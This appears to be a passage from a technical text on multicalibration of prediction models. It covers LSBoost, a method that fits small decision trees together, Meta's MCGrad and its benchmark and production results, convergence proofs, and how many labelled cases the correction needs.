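The corrections described so far need an auditor that searches for biased groups and a rule for patching them. Most people who run prediction models already have a simpler tool, software that fits a model by minimizing squared error. Globus-Harris and colleagues showed that it can do both jobs. Running an ordinary regression separately on the cases at each prediction level detects any group error there, and the regression's output is the correction. Later methods have made this faster and less sensitive to its settings, and Meta uses one of them on hundreds of models.

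### No better replacement on any level set

Let $H$ be the class of functions that a regression routine can return, such as all weighted sums of the recorded facts or all decision trees with one split. These functions can take any numerical value. A group is the special case of a function that equals 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. If $H$ contains a function $h$, it must also contain $ah+b$ for all numbers $a$ and $b$. Linear functions and trees meet this requirement, and a neural network meets it with two extra parameters.

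Take the level set of cases that receive the prediction $v$, and write $E_v$ for the average over it. Multicalibration on $H$ requires $E_v[h(x)(y-v)]=0$ for every $h$ in $H$ and every $v$. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that this is the same as requiring

$$E_v[(v-y)^2]\le E_v[(h(x)-y)^2]\quad\text{for every } h \text{ in } H \text{ and every } v.$$

In words, no function in $H$ can replace the prediction on one of its level sets and have lower squared error there.

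Both directions of the proof use the fact that a patch changing a prediction from $v$ to $v+d$ lowers a case's squared error by $2d(y-v)-d^2$.

Suppose multicalibration fails, so that some $h$ has $E_v[h(y-v)]=a>0$, after replacing $h$ with $-h$ if necessary. Replacing $v$ with $v+\eta h$ lowers the average squared error by $2\eta a-\eta^2E_v[h^2]$. This drop is largest at $\eta=a/E_v[h^2]$, where it equals $a^2/E_v[h^2]$. The function $v+\eta h$ belongs to $H$, so $H$ contains a better replacement for $v$. If $h$ is the indicator of a group that has bias $b$ and makes up a share $q$ of the level set, the drop is $qb^2$, the same as for the best patch.

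For the other direction, suppose that the predictor is calibrated and that some $h$ has a squared error lower than that of $v$ by $g$. With $d=h-v$, the algebra gives

$$g=2E_v[(h-v)(y-v)]-E_v[(h-v)^2].$$

Calibration makes the average of $y-v$ zero, so the first term equals $2E_v[h(y-v)]$. Therefore $E_v[h(y-v)]$ is at least $g/2$, and multicalibration fails for $h$. An uncalibrated predictor also fails multicalibration, because $H$ contains the constant functions.

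The example of groups A and B from the first section shows why the regression has to run on each level set. A regression of the errors on group membership over the whole population gives coefficients of zero, because each group's average error is zero. But among the people predicted at 0.3, the true rate is 0.4 in A and 0.2 in B. Regressing the outcomes on group membership within that level set gives these two rates, and using them as the predictions lowers the squared error there by 0.01.

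### Boosting by level set

Boosting combines many weak models, each only slightly better than a constant guess, into an accurate one. The theorem leads directly to a boosting algorithm, which Globus-Harris and colleagues call LSBoost. LSBoost uses a grid of $m$ equal steps between 0 and 1.

1. Round every prediction to the nearest grid point.
2. For each grid point, take the labelled cases with that prediction and fit a function from $H$ to their outcomes by squared loss.
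3. Replace each prediction with the output of the function fitted on its level set, and round again.
4. If the squared error fell by at least $1/m$, go back to step 2. Otherwise undo the last round and stop.

The squared error starts at 1 or less, so there are at most $m$ successful rounds. When the loop stops, the fitted functions had lowered squared error by less than $2/m$ before rounding, because rounding can add back at most $1/m$. By the theorem, the average over level sets of $(E_v[h(y-v)])^2$ is then at most $2/m$ for every $h$ in $H$ with values between −1 and 1. With 200 steps, this bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.1. Guaranteeing a root-mean-square error of 0.01 would take 20,000 steps.

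LSBoost corrects all the groups at one prediction level together, while the 2017 algorithm patches one cell at a time. LSBoost also trains on the original outcomes, whereas gradient boosting, the usual form of boosting for squared error, fits each new model to the current model's errors and adds it to the current model. People move between level sets as LSBoost runs. In the example, the members of B predicted at 0.3 move to 0.2, and the next round fits a single function to them and anyone else at 0.2.

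### When the loop reaches the lowest possible error

LSBoost stops when $H$ offers no further gain, which can leave a lot of removable error. Suppose there are two yes-or-no features, all four combinations are equally common, the event happens exactly when one feature is present without the other, and $H$ contains the trees with one split. No tree in $H$ improves on predicting 1/2 for everyone, because the event happens half the time on each side of any single split. Starting from that prediction, LSBoost stops immediately with a squared error of 0.25.

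A model that predicts 0.6 when the first feature is absent and 0.4 when it is present has a slightly higher squared error against $p^*$, 0.26. But its level sets separate the cases by the first feature, and within each level set a split on the second feature predicts the event perfectly, so one round starting from this model reduces the error to zero.

Globus-Harris and colleagues rule out the first outcome with a weak-learning condition. For a fixed margin $\gamma$, on every part of the population where $p^*$ has squared error more than $\gamma$ below that of the best constant, some function in $H$ must too. In the example, one-split trees fail this condition on the population as a whole.

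If the condition holds and the grid has $2/\gamma^2$ steps, LSBoost stops within $2/\gamma^2$ rounds, and its squared error is at most $2\gamma$ above that of $p^*$. The argument is simplest for a calibrated predictor, for which $v$ is already the best constant on its level set. If the predictor's squared error were more than $2\gamma$ above that of $p^*$, the level sets on which it is at least $\gamma$ worse would hold at least a share $\gamma$ of the population. By the condition, some function would lower the squared error by $\gamma$ on each of these sets, so another round would lower the overall squared error by $\gamma^2$. Rounding can undo at most half of that improvement, so LSBoost would not have stopped. With $\gamma=0.01$, LSBoost needs up to 20,000 rounds to bring its squared error within 0.02 of that of $p^*$.

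Nobody can check this condition without knowing $p^*$, so a version that replaces $p^*$ with a class of comparison models is easier to use. Suppose that whenever a comparison model beats the best constant on some part of the population, a function in $H$ beats it there too. Then any predictor that is exactly multicalibrated on $H$ has squared error no higher than the best comparison model's.

One-split trees meet this version of the condition for linear scores. If a weighted sum of features predicts the outcome better than a constant, at least one feature must correlate with the outcome, and so must some cut-off on that feature. A predictor that is multicalibrated for single cut-offs, such as "older than 70", is therefore at least as accurate as any points score that adds up the same features.

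### LSBoost in practice

Globus-Harris and colleagues first tested LSBoost on two artificial datasets of a million points, each with two features and an outcome that the features determine exactly. On a surface made of four cones, one-split trees with 500 level sets reproduced the shape after 199 rounds. The result also held on a million new points. On a more complicated hilly surface, all the tree classes succeeded but linear functions failed.

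They then compared LSBoost with gradient boosting on census records of 500,000 people, with a fifth held back for testing. The outcome was income, capped at $100,000 and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With one-split trees, LSBoost had lower squared error on the test data through a hundred rounds and much lower calibration error. With deeper trees, LSBoost overfitted and gradient boosting reached a lower squared error, though it did not minimise calibration error.

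Comparing LSBoost with gradient boosting round by round favours LSBoost, because each of its rounds trains up to one tree per level set, while a round of gradient boosting trains only one tree. LSBoost also trained faster for the same number of trees, because separate processors can fit the level sets at the same time. With 50 level sets, it trained 1,000 trees of depth three in 46 seconds, compared with 337 seconds for gradient boosting.

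### The cost of rounding in every round

Rounding can erase a correction. Suppose the grid points are 0.1 apart and the event happens to 34% of a group predicted at 0.3. The regression returns 0.34 for the group, and rounding moves the prediction back to 0.3. Further rounds will never fix this error.

A finer grid keeps the correction but leaves fewer cases in each level set. With 10,000 holdout cases and an event rate of 30%, each number fitted to noise adds about 0.00002 to the overall squared error, as calculated earlier for a single patch. If the regression fits one number for each of 20 groups in each level set, ten level sets add about 0.004 in a single round, and a hundred add about 0.04. Rounding well-calibrated predictions to ten intervals adds 0.0008, by the earlier calculation, so the finer grid adds far more error than it removes.

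The stopping rule prevents rounding errors from building up on the data used for fitting (see the section on squared error), but not on new cases. The noise fitted in one round affects which cases share a level set in the next, and a round that only fits noise still lowers the squared error on the fitting data. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon attribute the claim that a badly chosen grid does more damage with every round to folk theory, so it is not a proved result.

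Jin and colleagues measured how much the grid matters. In one of their tasks, a model estimates a person's age from a photograph, with ages rescaled to between 0 and 1. After correction with LSBoost, the worst group's calibration error was 0.042 with ten intervals, 0.020 with thirty and 0.051 with a hundred.

### A single fit with small trees

Jin and colleagues avoid the grid during the correction by using standard software to fit all their small decision trees together with squared loss. Each tree has two levels of splits, one on whether the original prediction is above some cut-off and one on membership of a group, so it adds one of four numbers to each prediction. The difference between two trees with different cut-offs can shift the predictions for one group within one range, which is what a multicalibration patch does.

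For a model with finitely many prediction values, Jin and colleagues prove that a sum of such trees can do exactly what a separate weighted sum of groups on each level set can do. One fit is therefore equivalent to the first round of LSBoost, without the rounding. But the fit changes the predictions, and the new level sets may have errors too. The guarantee therefore assumes loss saturation, meaning that a second fit starting from the corrected predictions would lower squared error by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. If rounding the final predictions adds $r$ to the squared error, the multicalibration error is at most $\sqrt{\epsilon+r}$, because with a larger error the second fit could lower squared error by more than $\epsilon$.

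In the paper's tests, a second fit barely changed the squared error on test data. The error went from 0.1432 to 0.1431 for income above $50,000 and from 0.0516 to 0.0517 for toxic comments, and it got slightly worse for skin lesions. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001 and rounding to fifty intervals adds 0.00003, the bound is about 0.011. However, the assumption concerns the best possible second fit, and these fits only approximate it because they stopped early to avoid overfitting.

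Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail when the original model contains no information. The four-row example in the previous section is such a case. The original model there is a constant, so the first fit can only add group totals, which leaves a squared error of 0.14 against $p^*$. A second fit removes all of that error, because the first created level sets that separate the cases.

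The table shows the calibration error of the worst group in four of their six tasks. The measure averages over nearby predictions instead of using intervals. Where a method needs a grid, the table gives the range of results over six grids of 10 to 100 intervals.

| Method | Skin lesions | Income above $50,000 | Toxic comments | Age from photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.291 | 0.282 | 0.119 | 0.111 |
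| Multiaccuracy (one linear fit) | 0.169 | 0.094 | 0.071 | 0.048 |
| Greedy patching of cells | 0.239–0.279 | 0.182–0.260 | 0.065–0.091 | 0.106–0.112 |
| LSBoost | 0.144–0.161 | 0.090–0.125 | 0.037–0.046 | 0.020–0.051 |
| Small trees | 0.089 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.021 |

The small trees did clearly better than the other methods on skin lesions and toxic comments. On income, their advantage over simple multiaccuracy was well within the variation between repeated runs. On age, LSBoost with thirty intervals did as well as the trees. Jin and colleagues tuned the two grid methods on a different measure, the multicalibration error on the same intervals. The small trees matched or beat them on that measure in most cases, even though the trees were fitted once and the other methods were tuned separately for each grid.

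### MCGrad

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that Meta developed for its own prediction systems. The user gives it a set of features to protect instead of a list of groups. The method trains gradient-boosted trees in rounds, and each round's prediction becomes an extra input feature for the next.

1. Set aside part of the labelled data for validation.
2. Train a set of trees on the features and the current predictions, and add their output to the log-odds of the current predictions.
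3. Multiply all the log-odds by a single number, chosen to give the best fit.
4. Measure the loss on the validation data. If it fell, go back to step 2.
5. Otherwise discard the last round, and repeat the successful rounds on all of the labelled data.

The trees minimise log loss (the cross-entropy of the section on multiaccuracy) instead of squared error, and its derivative with respect to the log-odds is $p-y$. When a round has fitted the trees as well as possible, the remaining errors therefore have a zero average product with every tree $h$:

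$$E[\,h(x,p_{t-1}(x))\,(y-p_t(x))\,]=0.$$

This would be multicalibration if the tree used the new prediction $p_t$ instead of the old one, $p_{t-1}$. The two match once a round stops changing the predictions, so MCGrad runs several rounds.

Step 3 saves time. Boosting software takes small steps to avoid overfitting, which leaves the log-odds slightly too small overall. Trees would need many splits to multiply every prediction by 1.02, for example.

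Suppose a tree puts 160 cases with a true rate of 0.5% in one leaf. About 45% of the time, none of them has the event, and the fit pushes all their predictions towards zero. MCGrad therefore also requires the sum of $p(1-p)$ in each leaf to be at least 20. This takes 80 cases at a prediction of 50%, but about 4,000 at 0.5%.

### The MCGrad benchmark

Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with three other methods on 11 datasets, using each to correct a logistic regression. The other methods were the 2017 algorithm, the small trees of Jin and colleagues, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising curve to the predictions and ignores groups. The datasets had between 11,000 and 3.2 million cases and covered census tasks, bank marketing, credit default, mortgages and medical visits.

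The measure of multicalibration error finds, for each group, the range of predictions over which the total difference between outcomes and predictions is largest. It divides that difference by the standard deviation that chance would produce, then takes the largest result over all groups. The benchmark measured accuracy by log loss and by the area under the precision-recall curve, which reflects how well a model ranks cases with the event above the others. It did not report squared error. The table gives average changes relative to the logistic regression.

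| Method | Multicalibration error, many generated groups | Multicalibration error, short list of groups | Log loss | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | −56.1% | −54% | −10.4% | +8.1% |
| Small trees | −11.9% | −51% | −1.8% | +0.8% |
| Isotonic regression | −9.6% | −16% | about 0 | −1% |
| 2017 algorithm | −1.4% | −36% | about 0 | −5% |

On the short lists, with fewer than 15 groups per dataset, the small trees did nearly as well as MCGrad, which was best on 5 of the 11 datasets. The gap was wider on the large collections of groups generated from the features, where MCGrad was best on 10 datasets and the older methods increased the original model's error on 3 or 4. Isotonic regression had the lowest calibration error for the population as a whole, the only thing it directly optimises.

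Some of MCGrad's gain in accuracy probably comes from using a stronger model rather than from group corrections. MCGrad trains boosted trees on the same features as the logistic regression, and boosted trees can learn many patterns that a logistic regression misses. The benchmark cannot separate the two effects.

Running more than one round helped a great deal. On 6 of the 11 datasets, the multicalibration error was more than twice as high when training stopped after one round. On four of the large census tasks, the number of rounds selected using validation data was between 20 and 35. Jin and colleagues found almost nothing left for a second fit to correct, but an MCGrad round is small, with 94 trees of at most five leaves each. Some of the gain from later rounds may therefore come from having more trees.

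MCGrad also predicts faster when there are many groups, because it does not need to look up each one. With 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds per case, compared with about 1,300 for the small trees and 5,000 for the 2017 algorithm.

### Results at Meta

Meta's production models are a better test of the correction because many were already strong. On one internal platform, Tax and colleagues applied MCGrad to 27 models that were themselves boosted trees. The existing versions already used Platt scaling, which adjusts predictions with a two-parameter S-shaped curve. In live experiments, the MCGrad version did significantly better than the existing version for 24 of the 27 models and replaced it in those cases.

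Exact figures survive for only the four most recent of these deployments, and squared error for three of them.

| Model | Squared error, Platt scaling | Squared error, MCGrad | Ranking, Platt scaling | Ranking, MCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not available | not available | 0.530 | 0.657 |
| 2 | 0.0117 | 0.0116 | 0.182 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 0.0642 | 0.0632 | 0.216 | 0.230 |
| 4 | 0.0394 | 0.0365 | 0.627 | 0.635 |

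Squared error fell modestly for the three models, by 0.5%, 1.6% and 7.2%, and none of them lost accuracy. For model 2, ranking improved by a third while squared error changed little. The event it predicts is probably rare, in which case most of the squared error comes from chance that no model can remove.

On a second platform, Tax and colleagues compared 120 production models with and without MCGrad. MCGrad improved log loss for 88.7% of them, by 1.4% for the median model, and cut the median calibration error by about half. In a later round of 65 models, it improved log loss for 80.3%.

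Some models got worse despite early stopping. In the second round, the log loss of the model at the 90th percentile rose by 1.75%. The researchers examined a sample of the worst cases and traced most to engineers' mistakes in setting up the training and test data, which sometimes came from different populations. Early stopping gives little protection when the populations differ, because the validation data come from the same population as the training data.

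### Which updates the learner needs

MCGrad worked in practice before anyone could explain in general why. In September 2026, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon analysed a simplified version that uses squared loss. Each round trains a model on the features and the current prediction, and the model's output becomes the new prediction. The loop stops when a round lowers squared error by less than a threshold $\kappa$, so it has at most $1/\kappa$ successful rounds.

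Suppose the learner can change a prediction $u$ to $u+\eta\,b(x)\,c(u)$ for any step size $\eta$, where $b$ is a test function of the case, $c$ is a function of the current prediction, and both take values between −1 and 1. Let $\rho$ be the average of $b(x)\,c(p(x))\,(y-p(x))$. The best step lowers squared error by at least $\rho^2$. When the loop stops, no update can lower squared error by more than $\kappa$, so $|\rho|$ is at most $\sqrt{\kappa}$. The guarantee therefore depends on which functions $c$ the learner can combine with $b$. In the table, $K$ is the number of intervals used to round the final predictions, and $J$ is the number of ranges into which the values of $b$ are divided.

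| Update the learner can make | Guarantee when the loop stops | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Shift everyone by $\eta b(x)$ | Multiaccuracy | $\sqrt{\kappa}$ |
| Shift the cases in one prediction interval by $\eta b(x)$ | Multicalibration, after rounding | $K\sqrt{\kappa}+1/K$ |
| Shift all cases by $\eta b(x)$, up in some intervals and down in others | Multicalibration, after rounding | $\sqrt{\kappa}+1/K$ |
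| Shift by $\eta$ the cases in one prediction interval and one range of $b(x)$ | Level-set multicalibration, after rounding | $KJ\sqrt{\kappa}+1/K$ |

A more flexible update can greatly reduce the number of rounds. For an error of 0.1 with 20 intervals, the rounding term accounts for 0.05. If each update can shift only one interval, $\kappa$ has to be 0.00000625, which allows up to 160,000 rounds. If one update can shift all the intervals in different directions, $\kappa=0.0025$ is enough, and the limit is 400 rounds. But more flexible updates are harder to learn and need more data.

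Level-set multicalibration, the strongest of these guarantees, requires the predictions to be right for every combination of a prediction level and a value of $b$. Suppose the new model predicts 0.4 for some people, and $b$ is an older risk score that gives 0, 0.5 or 1 to equal numbers of them. If the true rates for these three sets of people are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, the errors are −0.1, +0.2 and −0.1. These average to zero, both on their own and after multiplying by the score. The new model therefore passes ordinary multicalibration for $b$ at this prediction level, but it fails the level-set version. If $b$ only marks membership in a group, the two conditions are equivalent as long as the model is also calibrated overall.

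The number of splits in each tree determines which row of the table applies. A tree with several splits can select the cases in a group whose predictions fall within a given interval. A one-split tree can shift cases according to a feature or their prediction, but not both. By the same argument, a loop with one-split trees ends in calibrated multiaccuracy and can leave reversed predictions inside a group.

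Globus-Harris and Livni Navon also give an example of a learner that cannot use the current prediction. The true probability is 0.4 when a feature $x$ is below 0.5 and 0.6 when it is above, and the learner can only add straight lines in $x$. The line with the lowest squared error rises from 0.35 to 0.65. Among people predicted between 0.4 and 0.5, the average prediction is 0.45, but the event happens to 40%. Adding another line cannot lower the squared error, and rounding the predictions does not remove this gap.

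### Why one rounding remains

Even with a suitable learner, the raw predictions can be badly calibrated, as in the earlier example with predictions of 0.549 and 0.551. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon show that a boosting loop alone can cause this problem. Let $x$ be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with that range divided into 1,000 strips. The true probability is $x+0.1$ in every other strip and $x-0.1$ in the rest, apart from adjustments near the ends. A learner that uses straight lines on intervals cannot follow a pattern this fine, and its predictions settle close to $x$.

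Almost every prediction then belongs to a single value of $x$, where the event rate is 0.1 above or below the prediction. Rounding the predictions to ten intervals puts about a hundred strips in each interval. The predictions are too high in half of these strips and too low in the other half, so the errors cancel. Rounding raises squared error by only about 0.0008.

In this method, only the final rounding can raise the squared error on the population, because every earlier round lowers it. The limits from the section on squared error apply to that step. The user can try several grids after training and choose the best one without repeating the boosting. A fine grid still needs more data, because the learner can shift many narrow intervals separately.

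### Does the loop settle down?

MCGrad's guarantee depends on the predictions changing less and less from round to round, which Tax and colleagues did not prove. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues proved this in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026). Standard results on boosting assume that the input features stay the same, but here one of them changes in every round.

The argument is simplest for squared loss with full steps and a perfect fit in each round. Each round is then a projection, so squared error falls by exactly the average squared change in the predictions. The total fall cannot exceed the starting squared error. If that is 0.2, at least one of the first 20 rounds must have an average squared change of 0.01 or less, or a root-mean-square change of at most 0.1. Just before that round, the average product of the errors with any test function with values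 between −1 and 1 is at most 0.1. In general, the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds. If the trees are not fitted perfectly, some error may remain however many rounds are run.

Globus-Harris and Livni Navon describe this as an average-case guarantee, because Haimovich and colleagues combine the errors of a finite class of test functions into a single number. An average can hide a large error on one group, since an error of 0.5 on one of 1,000 test functions adds only 0.0005 to it. Multicalibration limits every error separately. On the training data the difference is smaller than it sounds, because the argument above also limits each function's error separately.

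The two analyses differ more on new cases. The guarantee of Haimovich and colleagues covers log loss and learners whose output changes smoothly with the current prediction, which excludes ordinary trees because their output jumps at each split. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon cover trees with ordinary splits and also show what remains true after the predictions are rounded.

Using predictions as features can cause overfitting. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon construct a class of functions so simple that it cannot fit every pattern of high and low values on three points. When one function in the class takes the output of another as an input, the combination can fit any pattern on any number of points. Their construction needs infinitely precise numbers, so it does not describe real trees, but it shows that combining simple functions this way can produce a complex one.

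In experiments by Haimovich and colleagues on five datasets, the group errors on the training data fell steadily. On held-out data they fell at first but then rose on several datasets, by up to about a third on the smaller ones. The three datasets with at most 2,000 cases reached their lowest held-out error within two rounds, and the two with more than 20,000 did so at around round six. Their theory suggests that the useful number of rounds grows with the cube root of the number of labelled cases, so doubling that number of rounds takes eight times as much data.

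## How much labelled data does the wrapper need?

The theorems about squared error assume exact population averages, but the wrapper estimates them from a sample of holdout cases. If its estimate for a cell is mostly noise, the patch raises squared error on new cases. This increase doesn't show up in the holdout data, because fitting their noise lowers the squared error measured on them.

### A patch fitted to noise

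Take a cell in which everyone has the same prediction and the event happens at a true rate $r$. Let $b$ be the cell's true bias and $n$ its number of labelled cases. The wrapper shifts the predictions to match the rate among those $n$ cases. Since the squared sampling error of that rate averages $r(1-r)/n$, as noted earlier, squared error in the cell falls on average by

$$b^2-\frac{r(1-r)}{n}\ \text{ on new cases,}\qquad b^2+\frac{r(1-r)}{n}\ \text{ on the holdout cases.}$$

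With $n = 25$ labelled cases and a rate of $r = 0.3$, the noise term is 0.0084. If the cell's true bias is $b = 0.05$, its squared bias is only 0.0025, so the patch raises squared error in the cell by 0.0059 on average, even though the error appears to fall by 0.0109 on the holdout data. The patch breaks even when $n$ reaches $r(1-r)/b^2$.

| True bias | Squared bias | Labelled cases needed to break even at a rate of 0.3 |
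|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 84 |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 525 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 2,100 |

These counts apply to a cell picked before looking at the data. A wrapper checks many cells and patches the ones that seem worst, so it tends to pick cells with unrepresentative samples. Suppose a cell's prediction and true rate are both 0.3, so it needs no correction. With 25 labelled cases, its observed rate is off by 0.1 or more about 38% of the time. Among 200 such cells (20 groups times ten intervals), about 77 would look biased by that much, and patching any of them would add at least 0.01 to the squared error in that cell. With 250 labelled cases per cell, each has less than a one in a thousand chance of looking that biased.

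### When the groups are fixed in advance

Checking many groups costs surprisingly little data if the list is fixed before anyone looks at the outcomes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, implies that the observed rates in $k$ groups are all within $\alpha$ of the truth with probability at least $1-\delta$ if each group has

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2\alpha^2}$$

labelled members. For $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is 334 members for 20 groups and 941 for the 3.7 million groups that combinations of four attributes can define. If the smallest group holds 10% of the population, a sample of about 9,400 contains enough members of every group.

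Multiaccuracy fits this case. The wrapper's patches change a group's average prediction, but never its members or their outcomes. It can compute the average prediction from unlabelled cases, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues treat as cheap and leave out of their counts. They prove that a number of labelled cases of order

$$\frac{\log|C|}{\alpha^2\gamma}$$

is enough for multiaccuracy. Before constants and logarithms, this is 1,000 cases at $\alpha=\gamma=0.1$.

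### When earlier answers shape later questions

For multicalibration, the wrapper also groups people by their current predictions. Earlier patches changed those predictions using the holdout outcomes, so by the second round the wrapper is checking cells that the same data helped to create.

This can go badly wrong. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening to everyone, the model correctly predicts 0.5, and the holdout data contain 1,000 cases with 100 meaningless yes-or-no attributes. For each attribute, a wrapper with a tiny tolerance slightly raises the predictions for whichever half of the cases, yes or no, had the event more often, and lowers them for the other half. Each adjustment is harmless on its own, but together they push predictions above 0.5 for people with many of the attribute values that happened to go with the event in this sample.

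Among the holdout cases, the event happened to about 60% of the nearly 500 people now predicted above 0.5. The ten-point gap is more than four standard errors, so any ordinary test would treat it as a real bias, and the wrapper would raise these people's predictions to 0.6. Among new cases, the rate in that cell is still 50%, so the patch adds 0.01 to the cell's squared error.

The simplest remedy is to draw fresh labelled data for every patch. Each cell is then fixed before the wrapper reads the outcomes used to check it, so the ordinary bounds apply. But the total number of labelled cases needed is the number per patch times the number of patches.

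Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead reuse one holdout sample and add enough random noise to the answers to make the procedure differentially private, which means that replacing any single case in the sample hardly changes the probability of any result. Differential privacy was invented to protect the people in a dataset, but it also limits overfitting. If one holdout case were exchanged for a new case from the population, the wrapper would still choose each possible cell with nearly the same probability. Its choice therefore cannot be tailored to that holdout case, so the rate in the chosen cell must be about the same among holdout cases and new ones.

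This is why the checking routine from the section on finding group errors returns a number only for cells that are clearly off. The amount of labelled data needed grows with the square root of the number of checks that return a number, but barely grows with the number that return "close enough". Nearly all of the 37 million checks in one pass over every four-attribute group therefore require almost no additional data.

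The resulting rate for multicalibration is of order

$$\frac{\log|C|}{\alpha^{11/2}\,\gamma^{3/2}}.$$

The table compares the rates in the 2017 paper at $\alpha=\gamma=0.1$, with intervals of width 0.1. It leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Task | Rate | Labelled cases |
|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | $1/(\alpha^2\gamma)$ | 1 thousand |
| Multicalibration, if the cells were known in advance | $1/(\alpha^4\gamma)$ | 100 thousand |
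| Multicalibration, private answers from one sample | $1/(\alpha^{11/2}\gamma^{3/2})$ | 10 million |
| Multicalibration, fresh data for every patch | $1/(\alpha^8\gamma^2)$ | 10 billion |

At these settings, a wrapper that doesn't know the cells in advance needs 100 times as much data with private answers and 100,000 times as much with fresh data. Lowering the tolerance to 0.01 raises the amount needed with private answers to about 3 trillion cases, more than any hospital or lender will have. These are worst-case amounts, and a wrapper that makes a few large corrections needs far less data.

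### The best possible rate

For almost a decade, nobody knew how much of the 2017 rate was unavoidable. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), Collina and colleagues settled how the number of labelled cases needed depends on the error. They measure error by the worst group's expected calibration error, which adds up the gaps at every prediction value, weighting each by population share. They prove that, up to logarithmic factors, reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ labelled cases and no method can do better.

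The table restates earlier guarantees in the same measure, again without constants and logarithms.

| Method | Rate | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSBoost | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ | 10 billion | $10^{20}$ |
| 2017 algorithm | $\varepsilon^{-7}$ | 10 million | 100 trillion |
| First conversion of an online algorithm | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | 10 thousand | 100 million |
| Collina and co-authors | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | 1 thousand | 1 million |

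The column for $\varepsilon=0.01$ is more useful because each group's gap is weighted by its share of the population. Keeping the average gap to 0.1 inside a group that makes up 10% of the population requires $\varepsilon=0.01$, which takes about a million cases.

A calculation in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) shows where the exponent 3 comes from. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probability of every case and makes a million forecasts. If every forecast were a different number, no outcomes could be averaged together, and each would count as a large error. The forecaster therefore rounds to 100 levels, which can shift each forecast by about 0.01, or 10,000 in total. Each level receives 10,000 cases, and the number of events among them differs from its expected value by roughly 100, so the noise over all 100 levels also adds up to about 10,000. Using fewer levels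 would increase the rounding error, and using more would increase the noise. In general, the best number of levels is the cube root of the number of cases, and the error per case is one over that cube root.

This calculation does not rule out a better forecaster, so the lower bound needs a separate argument. Collina and colleagues construct a population with about $m=1/\varepsilon$ different records, whose event rates rise in steps from one record to the next. They pair it with a small collection of groups for which any multicalibrated predictor must be accurate on this population. A sufficiently accurate learner can work out exactly which set of rates it faces. To tell apart rates that differ by about $1/m$, it needs about $m^2$ cases for each record, or $m^3$ in all.

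This proof uses more hard groups as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For a fixed number of groups, $\varepsilon^{-2}$ labelled examples are enough, because one can split the population by every pattern of group membership and predict the observed rate in each part. Three groups give at most eight parts, but 20 can give more than a million. This method also discards the original model and any accuracy it had within each part.

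### Learning from a stream

The optimal method avoids the adaptivity problem by using each labelled case only once. It starts with an online algorithm, which predicts the outcome of one case at a time and receives the true outcome before moving to the next. Such algorithms guarantee a small multicalibration error for any sequence of cases, even one that an adversary chooses. The method then adapts the algorithm to an ordinary sample through online-to-batch conversion.

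1. Feed the labelled cases to the online algorithm one at a time.
2. Before each outcome arrives, store the algorithm's current rule for making predictions.
3. For a new case, pick one of the stored rules at random and use its prediction.

Each rule predicts a case's outcome before the algorithm has seen it, so the errors along the stream estimate the errors on new cases, apart from sampling noise.

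The result is a randomized predictor, so the same patient with the same record could get a risk of 0.3 in the morning and 0.5 in the afternoon. Averaging the stored rules would remove the randomness and could lower squared error but not raise it, though the average might not be calibrated. In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026), Noarov and Roth construct a calibrated predictor that always gives the same answer for the same record. Building it takes on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}+\varepsilon^{-2}\log|C|$ labelled cases. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the first term is a million, and the second adds only about 150,000 for 3.7 million groups.

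Their algorithm keeps a weight for every group, so its running time grows with the size of the class. In October 2026, Okoroafor removed that limitation with the routine described earlier, which returns the group that best fits a set of weighted cases. The method needs on the order of $d/\varepsilon^3$ labelled cases, while earlier methods that searched with such a routine needed at least $\varepsilon^{-7}$. Here $d$ is the VC dimension of the class, the largest number of cases from which its groups can pick out every subset.

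The 3.7 million four-attribute groups have a VC dimension of at most 21, because picking out every subset of 22 cases takes more than four million groups. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, Okoroafor's rate therefore gives about 21,000 cases, compared with about 3,100 for a method that can check every group. Okoroafor proves that for some classes, when $d$ is at least about $1/\varepsilon$, no method that relies only on such a routine can avoid needing the extra data. These classes contain hidden parameters, so the proof does not show that any explicitly described class is hard in this way.

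These methods also produce predictors that are awkward to deploy. Okoroafor's randomized predictor stores one rule per labelled case, and each prediction requires evaluating about $\varepsilon^{-3}$ groups. The deterministic version has to keep the records of many sample cases, which a hospital may not be allowed to distribute with a risk score.

If a finished predictor uses $m$ values, about $(d+m)/\varepsilon^2$ labelled cases are enough to estimate its error to within $\varepsilon$, although the computation can be very slow. The easier test, which allows a different worst group at each prediction value, needs about $md/\varepsilon^2$. With ten values, $d=21$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the two tests need about 3,100 and 21,000 cases.

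### Do the optimal methods preserve accuracy?

The methods that achieve the optimal multicalibration rates build a predictor from labelled cases, and their theorems limit only its group errors. The theorems do not guarantee that it will be as accurate as an existing model. As the section on squared error showed, a constant predictor can be multicalibrated but much less accurate than the model it replaces.

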